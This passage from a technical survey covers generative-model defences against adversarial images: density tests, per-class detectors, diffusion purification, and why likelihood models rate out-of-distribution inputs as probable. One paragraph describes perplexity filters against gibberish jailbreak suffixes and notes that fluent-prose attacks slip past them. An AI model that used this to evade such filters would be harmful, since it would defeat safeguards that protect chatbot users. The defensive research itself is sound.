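On CIFAR-10, two of Li and colleagues' classifiers labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly. A version of PixelCNN that takes the label as an input reached 72.4%, far below the about 95% that ordinary networks reach. Li and colleagues therefore ran their main test on two classes, airplanes and frogs. On those classes, the density tests failed to detect attacks with ε = 0.1, although people could see the changes.

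Part of the reason may be that the generative training objective depends very little on the class label. Good density models need about 3 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, or roughly 9,000 bits per picture. Knowing which of ten equally common classes a picture belongs to can save at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits on average, or 0.001 bits per dimension. A model that ignored the label would therefore lose almost nothing on its training objective, but it would be useless as a classifier. Using its capacity to model textures and edges improves the objective more.

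In 2019, Fetaya and co-workers trained robust class-conditional generative models on MNIST, but their models for CIFAR-10 were not robust, and they traced the failure to maximum-likelihood training. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier can fail to detect adversarial examples.

A density model can perform well on average on real pictures and still give adversarial pictures a higher density. One example is a mixture that gives 99% of the weight to a perfect model and 1% to a second model that produces only adversarial pictures. The density of a real picture falls by at most 1%, or 0.015 bits out of 9,000, so no test on real pictures would show a meaningful difference. But an adversarial picture now has at least a hundredth of the density that the second model gives it. That can easily exceed the density of a real picture if the adversarial pictures occupy a small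 enough region.

Li and colleagues improved their results by modelling the features of a VGG16, an ordinary image network, instead of the pixels. Their classifiers reached about 90% clean accuracy on all ten classes and were more robust than the VGG16 alone. Features from a convolutional layer worked clearly better than features from a later one. Wang and colleagues also found that attacks became harder to detect near the network's output. In the pixels, an image of a cat that the network labels "dog" is still close to other cats, but in the last hidden layer it can be very close to real dogs. The designer of a detector therefore has to choose between features that are easy to model and features in which the attack is still visible.

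### One detector per class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, brought attacks into the training of the generative model itself. They train a separate network h_k for each class k, which should answer 1 for real members of the class and 0 for everything else. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in S} L\bigl(h_k(x+\delta),\, 0\bigr)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Bigl[L\bigl(h_k(x),\, 1\bigr)\Bigr]$$

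where S is the set of changes within the budget. For the "cat" detector, PGD alters pictures of dogs, trucks and so on to make them score as cats, and training pushes their scores back down. The cats themselves stay unaltered, which is why Yin and colleagues call the method asymmetrical.

The altered pictures act like the output of a GAN's generator. With an unlimited budget, they would come to look like real cats, and the detector would end up giving the same output everywhere. The budget prevents this, so the detector's logit z_k(x) retains some information about how typical the picture is of its class. Yin and colleagues treat exp(z_k(x)) as proportional to the joint density of the picture and the class. They label a picture with the class that has the highest logit, and reject it if that logit is low.

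For the first two CIFAR-10 classes, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95 under attacks of size 8/255 aimed at the detectors. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 500 lowered these figures by less than 0.004. When the system accepted 95% of clean images, an attacker needed an average L2 change of 1.5 to defeat it on every image, compared with 1.1 for the best earlier detector.

When Yin and colleagues altered random noise to raise a detector's score for a class, the resulting images had recognisable features of that class. Images made similarly with an adversarially trained classifier were hard to recognise. But on CIFAR-10, the detectors' overall error rate under attack was similar to the classifier's 53%. Yin and colleagues describe the method as giving a performance guarantee, but they solve the inner maximisation with PGD, so the evidence is empirical. The robustness appears to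 come from adversarial training. The generative interpretation adds a way to reject inputs and makes the mistakes more meaningful, but it requires running one network per class.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced PixelCNNs and GANs as the usual choice for purification. They learn to remove random noise from pictures. DiffPure, which Nie and co-workers introduced in 2022, first adds noise to the input,

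$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

and then removes it step by step. If ᾱ_t is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 for each colour value. On the scale from −1 to 1 that these models usually use, a perturbation of 8/255 is only 0.063, so the noise should drown it out, and the denoiser should then produce a clean picture.

The reported robustness has fallen with more careful testing. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) lists the estimates for CIFAR-10. The original evaluation gave 70.64%, and two later ones with more suitable attacks gave 46.84% and 45.83%. A test that controlled the model's randomness gave 16.8%. By comparison, the best adversarially trained network keeps about 74%.

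Liu and Wei also found that purification moves pictures further from the clean original, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them back. Under PGD at 8/255, the average L2 distance from the clean picture was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. A version without random noise in the denoising steps also increased the distance, to 2.81. Visual similarity to the clean picture fell from 0.965 to 0.796 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. As a group, pictures resembled clean ones more closely after purification, but this did not reliably predict which models were more robust.

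They propose two other causes. The first is randomness. When they purified the same picture repeatedly with different random numbers, it moved in such different directions that the average correlation between runs was only 0.22. The model's own noise affected the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input did. An attacker who plans for one set of random numbers therefore does poorly against another, and averaging over many sets does not fully solve this. Liu and Wei regard this part of the robustness as gradient masking.

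The other cause is compression, which they consider genuine. They took many slightly altered versions of one picture and purified them all with the same random numbers, which reduced their average distance from their centre from about 1.00 to 0.24. A small change to the input therefore made an even smaller difference to what the classifier received, and models that compressed more were more robust. The compression acts mostly on changes that lead off the manifold and largely preserves changes along it. This supports part of the manifold argument, since the model does suppress unnatural variation, but it also means purification offers little protection against errors on the manifold.

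Researchers still disagree about whether randomness should count as protection. A deployed system can draw new random numbers for every picture and keep them secret, so the 16.8% figure depends on the attacker having more control than a real one may have. But an attacker who can submit many pictures needs only one favorable draw.

A diffusion model can also act as a generative classifier. Its training objective is closely related to a lower bound on the log-density, so the label under which it predicts the added noise most accurately is roughly the label under which the picture is most probable:

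$$\hat y = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon} \bigl\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) \bigr\rVert_2^2$$

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise ε, given the noisy picture, the noise level t and a candidate label y. Liu and Wei mention that researchers have used diffusion models as robust classifiers in this way. This removes the need for a vulnerable conventional classifier, but it is slow. With ten classes and 100 noise samples for each, one picture takes 1,000 passes through the network. The noise also makes these classifiers difficult to test, for the same reasons as with DiffPure.

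### Perplexity filters for text

Language models allow a similar test for text. Such a model gives each word or word fragment (a token) a probability based on the text before it, just as a PixelCNN does for colour values. The *perplexity* of a text with n tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

and a filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is too high. Some automated attacks on chatbots append a string of near-gibberish to a request, and this is where the filter works best. If 20 ordinary tokens have a typical probability of 1/20 and 20 gibberish tokens have one of 1/10,000, the gibberish raises the perplexity from 20 to 447. In a prompt with 980 ordinary tokens, the same gibberish raises it only to about 23, so a filter has to check short stretches of text separately. Computer code, rare languages and lists of names can also have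 high perplexity, which leads to false alarms. And an attack in fluent prose has a low perplexity, so the filter lets it through.

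## Why do generative models sometimes rate foreign inputs as more likely than real ones?

A detector that rejects low-density inputs works only if inputs unlike the training data get low densities. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such inputs can get high densities instead, even when no person would confuse them with the training pictures.

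### House numbers among the animals

They trained Glow on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN's house numbers. Glow is a *normalising flow*, a generative model that turns a picture x into a code f(x) of the same size through a series of reversible steps. The codes should follow a standard normal distribution. The density of a picture depends on the density of its code and on how much the steps stretch the space around the picture:

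$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The table gives the average bits per dimension on test pictures. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
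| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for pictures of house numbers than for new CIFAR-10 pictures. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore assigned a typical house-number picture about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also rated the foreign inputs as more likely on both pairs of datasets. Glow rated house numbers as more likely than faces after training on CelebA, and more likely than ImageNet pictures after training on ImageNet. Averaging five separately trained Glows barely changed the result, and stopping the training early would not have helped either. But the effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely. Pictures of a single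 flat colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

Yet the pictures that the CIFAR-10 model generates never look like house numbers.

### Density is not probability

A density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have a very high density but almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but a typical sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 away, because its squared length is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each. At that distance the natural logarithm of the density is 3,072/2 = 1,536 lower than at the centre, but fewer than one sample in a trillion falls within 50 of the centre. Samples there are rare because the region has so little volume. Doubling the radius of a ball from 27.7 to 55.4 lowers the density at its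 edge by a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰ but increases its volume by a factor of about 10⁹²⁵.

The shell that contains nearly all the samples is the distribution's *typical set*. More generally, an input x is typical if −log p(x) is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average of −log p(x). The centre of the normal distribution is the most likely single point, but it is far from typical. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that images of house numbers likewise have high likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model without being typical.

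The bits per dimension suggest how little total probability the CIFAR-10 model gives to house numbers. House numbers take 0.332 more bits per dimension under this model than under one trained on house numbers, or about 1,020 more bits per picture. Their density is therefore about 10³⁰⁷ times lower under the CIFAR-10 model. If the model trained on house numbers puts nearly all its probability on them, the CIFAR-10 model puts only about 10⁻³⁰⁷ on them. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it shows why nobody would ever see a house number among the CIFAR-10 model's samples.

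Typicality explains how inputs can have a high density yet be absent from the model's samples, but not why their density is high. In the 2018 experiment, the codes of the house numbers had slightly lower densities than the codes of CIFAR-10 pictures, so being near the centre of the code space does not explain the result. The stretching term more than made up the difference.

### Same average, less variation

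Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the stretching term was the cause by building a version of Glow in which the term is the same for every picture. This version still gave house numbers the higher density, and it is simple enough to analyse.

Suppose a model describes one feature as normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and real data fit this exactly. The log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so its average over real data is −0.5 plus the constant. For foreign data with the same mean but a variance of 0.5, the average is −0.25 plus the constant. With 3,072 independent features like this one, the average total log-density is 768 higher for the foreign data than for the real data.

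For the general case, they expanded the log-density of the model to second order around a point x₀, taken as the mean of both datasets. If p\* is the training distribution, q the foreign one, and Σ their covariance matrices, the difference in average log-density is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\bigr\}$$

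Where the log-density curves downwards, the dataset with less variance comes out ahead. For the simplified Glow, with house numbers as the foreign data, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\bigl(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\bigr)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the codes, and the αs depend on the network's weights. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much more CIFAR-10 varies than SVHN in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. Squares are never negative, so the expression cannot give CIFAR-10 the higher density, whatever the weights. Nalisnick and colleagues write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They confirmed one prediction by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the densities of both datasets.

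They call the approximation crude, and the formula covers only the simplified model. Variance also doesn't explain some other cases. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary Glow model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on twelve datasets. One was uniform random noise. Its variance is only about a third higher than CIFAR-10's, but the model gave it densities so low that they separated it perfectly from real pictures. MNIST digits are mostly black and so lie far from the average CIFAR-10 picture, but almost all of them got higher densities than CIFAR-10 pictures.

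### Simple pictures take fewer bits

Serrà and colleagues propose that the density mostly reflects how complex a picture is. A standard identity from information theory shows how this can happen. If pictures come from a distribution q and we encode them with a model p, the average cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log_2 p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$$

The entropy H(q) is the average number of bits needed under a perfect model of q, and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed under the wrong model. Glow trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits for them. If we take this as their entropy, the CIFAR-10 model needs 0.332 extra bits. House numbers are so simple that the total, 2.389 bits, is still far below the 3.464 bits for CIFAR-10. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise notes that the problem arises particularly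 when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. The effect does not reverse when the model is trained on house numbers, because CIFAR-10 pictures have a higher entropy and also need extra bits under that model.

Serrà and colleagues measured a picture's complexity by its size after lossless compression, as in a PNG file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-density was below −0.9, so file size alone would detect foreign pictures about as well as the density does. The density also kept rising as they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, but this experiment is less decisive because averaging lowers the noise's variance as well as its complexity.

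Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high S means that the picture is suspect. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 in the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.6. Their scores are −1.0 and −0.2, so the house number now looks more foreign. The correction needs no foreign data and no second training run. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

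| Foreign pictures | Glow, density | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well on house numbers but much less well on photographs as complex as the training data. The last row should be 0.5, since those pictures are not foreign. Glow scores 0.618 there, so part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably comes from the difference between pictures it has trained on and new ones.

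### Background and content

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached a similar idea by studying bacterial DNA. They trained a model on short DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tried to detect classes that biologists discovered later. The AUROC was only 0.626, because the density depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. That share is a poor guide to whether the sequence contains patterns specific to the known bacteria. In Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, the density similarly depends on the share of black pixels, which has a correlation of 0.85 with the log-density.

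One detection method is to train a second, "background" model on copies of the data with some letters or pixels, typically 10–20%, replaced at random. The replacements destroy most of the specific patterns in the data but keep its general statistics. An input's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' densities, log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p is the original model's density and p₀ is the background model's.

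Suppose the main model and the background model both use 0.1 bits for each black background pixel. For each other pixel, the main model uses 5 bits in a garment and 8 in a digit, while the background model uses 8 in either. Under the main model, a shirt image with 400 background pixels and 384 others takes 1,960 bits, and a digit image with 640 background pixels and 144 others takes 1,216. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the main model alone rates the digit as more likely. The background model uses 3,112 bits for the shirt and 1,216 for the digit. The main model therefore uses 1,152 fewer bits than the background model for the shirt and the same number for the digit, so the likelihood ratio ranks the shirt higher.

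The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits under a Fashion-MNIST model, from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model, and from 0.626 to 0.755 for the bacteria. For these results, Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate and other settings using a separate set of known foreign data, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures for the test on house numbers. They report that simulated foreign data can also be used to choose the replacement rate.

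The two explanations overlap because empty backgrounds also compress best. A compressor can even serve as the background model if we treat 2^(−file size in bits) as a probability. S is then also a likelihood ratio, with the sign reversed.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

None of this explains why a model that has seen only clothing should be good at encoding digits. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the answer inside the flows. A typical flow consists of coupling layers, each of which leaves some of the pixels, x_A, unchanged and uses them to transform the rest, x_B:

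$$y_B = \bigl(x_B + t(x_A)\bigr)\,\exp\bigl(s(x_A)\bigr)$$

The stretching term is the sum of the values of s, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies y_B, and the normal distribution gives large codes a low density. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where −t(x_A) predicts x_B accurately. If the prediction is usually within 0.1, the layer can magnify the error tenfold and gain log 10 ≈ 2.3 per pixel. If it is usually within 0.01, the gain is 4.6.

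In a common design, x_A and x_B alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the layer can predict each pixel from its neighbours, which works for almost any picture with smooth areas. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a flow trained on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well. When they hid the top or bottom half of the picture instead, the later layers still predicted it, even for digits, because earlier layers had stored information about one half in the other.

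Flows can tell the datasets apart, and did so when Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to give one dataset high densities and the other low ones. Ordinary training does not include this objective. Many models fit the training pictures equally well, and the architecture largely determines which foreign pictures get high densities. Narrowing the networks that compute s and t improved detection, as did training the flow on high-level features instead of pixels.

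PixelCNNs have no coupling layers and fail in the same way, so coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects diffusion models, especially their likelihood terms for low noise levels. The common factor is probably that most of the bits in an image encode fine detail, which all these models learn to predict from nearby pixels.

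The distribution of the codes also affects the density a model assigns to foreign inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, replaced the usual single-peaked distribution with a mixture, which lowered the densities of MNIST under a Fashion-MNIST model and of SVHN under a CIFAR-10 model. This is compatible with the second-order analysis, because that analysis assumes that the logarithm of the code density curves downwards everywhere, which is not true of a mixture with separate peaks.

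### Is the model wrong, or the question?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that generative models rate foreign inputs as more likely than real ones because of estimation error. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures never produces a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, and a simple threshold would catch them all. As with the mixture of real and adversarial pictures in the previous section, the error can be too small to affect the training loss noticeably. The misplaced probability may be only about 10⁻³⁰⁷.

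Kamkari and co-workers explained the paradox in 2024 by showing that a region with a tiny probability can still have a high density if its intrinsic dimension is low. Suppose a wide normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a narrow one differs only in having a standard deviation of 0.01 in 500 of them. The narrow one's density at its centre is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as high. Even if a model gives the narrow one a weight of only 10⁻³⁰⁷, its density there is still 10⁶⁹³ times that of the wide one. Simple pictures vary in fewer ways, so a model can easily concentrate density around them. Kamkari and co-workers therefore treat a high density as suspicious when the local dimension is low.

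Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020 that even a perfect density model can fail to detect foreign inputs, because densities depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we record the square root of each pixel's brightness v instead of v itself. The new density is the old one multiplied by 2√v for every pixel, which is 0.2 for a dark pixel with v = 0.01 and 1.8 for a bright one with v = 0.81. An all-bright picture therefore gains a factor of nine per pixel over an all-dark one, or 3.17 bits per dimension, about three times the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10. The ranking by density may change even though the pictures and the probability of any set of them stay the same.

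The argument about coordinates does not contradict the one about estimation error, because a change of coordinates cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one. It matters for foreign inputs that the true distribution could occasionally produce, and for trained models, which typically give every picture some density. A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels.

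Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, conclude that a density answers a different question from the one a detector should ask. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Suppose real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data one with mean 2 and the same variance. The correct density model has mean 0 and flags values far from zero on either side, for an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model with a mean far below zero flags large values and achieves 0.921, because it happens to err in the useful direction.

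In another of their examples, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common and a model learns the frequency of each breed, it rates any particular dog as a hundred times less likely than any particular cat. This difference doesn't help detect animals that are neither. To do that, the model would have to ignore breed, but which differences to ignore depends on what the user counts as foreign.

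Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models. They fitted a normal distribution to each class's features in a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and detection steadily improved as they made the fit worse by gradually replacing the covariances with a trivial one. Among flows trained on faces, those with the worst likelihoods were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point better likelihoods made detection worse. Using the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent image generator, as a detector worked fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on textures.

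### Testing for typicality

If densities can be suspiciously high as well as suspiciously low, a detector can reject both. The 2019 typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues takes a batch of M pictures and computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H \right|$$

where Ĥ is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. It raises an alarm if ε̂ exceeds nearly all the values for batches drawn at random from held-out real pictures. The test needs no foreign data, but it does need batches in which all the pictures come from the same source.

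With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test raised false alarms on about 1% of batches. It detected 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and all batches of ten, but only about 20% of batches of 150 CIFAR-100 pictures. For a Glow model trained on CelebA, the average density of CIFAR-10 pictures was so close to that of faces that no threshold could separate them. A PixelCNN trained on clothing had the same problem with NotMNIST, a set of printed letters, although the test caught nearly all batches of two letters when it used a variational autoencoder.

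Li and colleagues also question which property should determine whether an input is typical. In the 3,072-dimensional normal distribution, the centre has an atypical length of zero, but its average coordinate equals the expected value. A test of length would therefore flag it, while a test of the average would not. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has the typical length of √3,072, but its average coordinate is 55 standard deviations from the expected value, so only the test of the average would flag it.

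Choi and co-workers proposed another fix, which is to train several generative models and penalise inputs to which the models assign different densities. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's reported performance. Ren and colleagues tested it with five models and measured an AUROC of only 0.221 for detecting images of digits among images of clothing.

More recent work tries to use more information from the model than a single likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) converts an input into a flow's noise space and tests how well the result fits the noise distribution. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce the evidence to one or a few numbers. Its method compares batches using the likelihoods at many points inside a probabilistic circuit, a generative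 model that combines simple distributions through sums and products. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses entropy to address the problem in flows.

### Reading the density of a suspect picture

A very low density is good evidence that a picture is odd, though the cause may be harmless grain or an unusually detailed scene. This is why PixelDefend's p-values could flag many adversarial images that weren't designed to evade detection. A high density, however, is not evidence that a picture is normal, since a blank square gets a higher density than any photograph of a frog.

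Differences in complexity between pictures can also make a perturbation harder to detect. If an attack raises the negative log-likelihood of a picture of a plane against a clear sky by 0.1 bits per dimension, the picture may still score as more likely than an untouched picture of a frog among leaves. Subtracting the compressed size would remove some of this variation between scenes, but a noisy perturbation also makes the compressed file larger, which could cancel part of the increase. The AUROCs above come from pictures in other datasets, so they do not show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers would have to compare the corrected scores of the same pictures before and after an attack, with random noise of equal size as a control.
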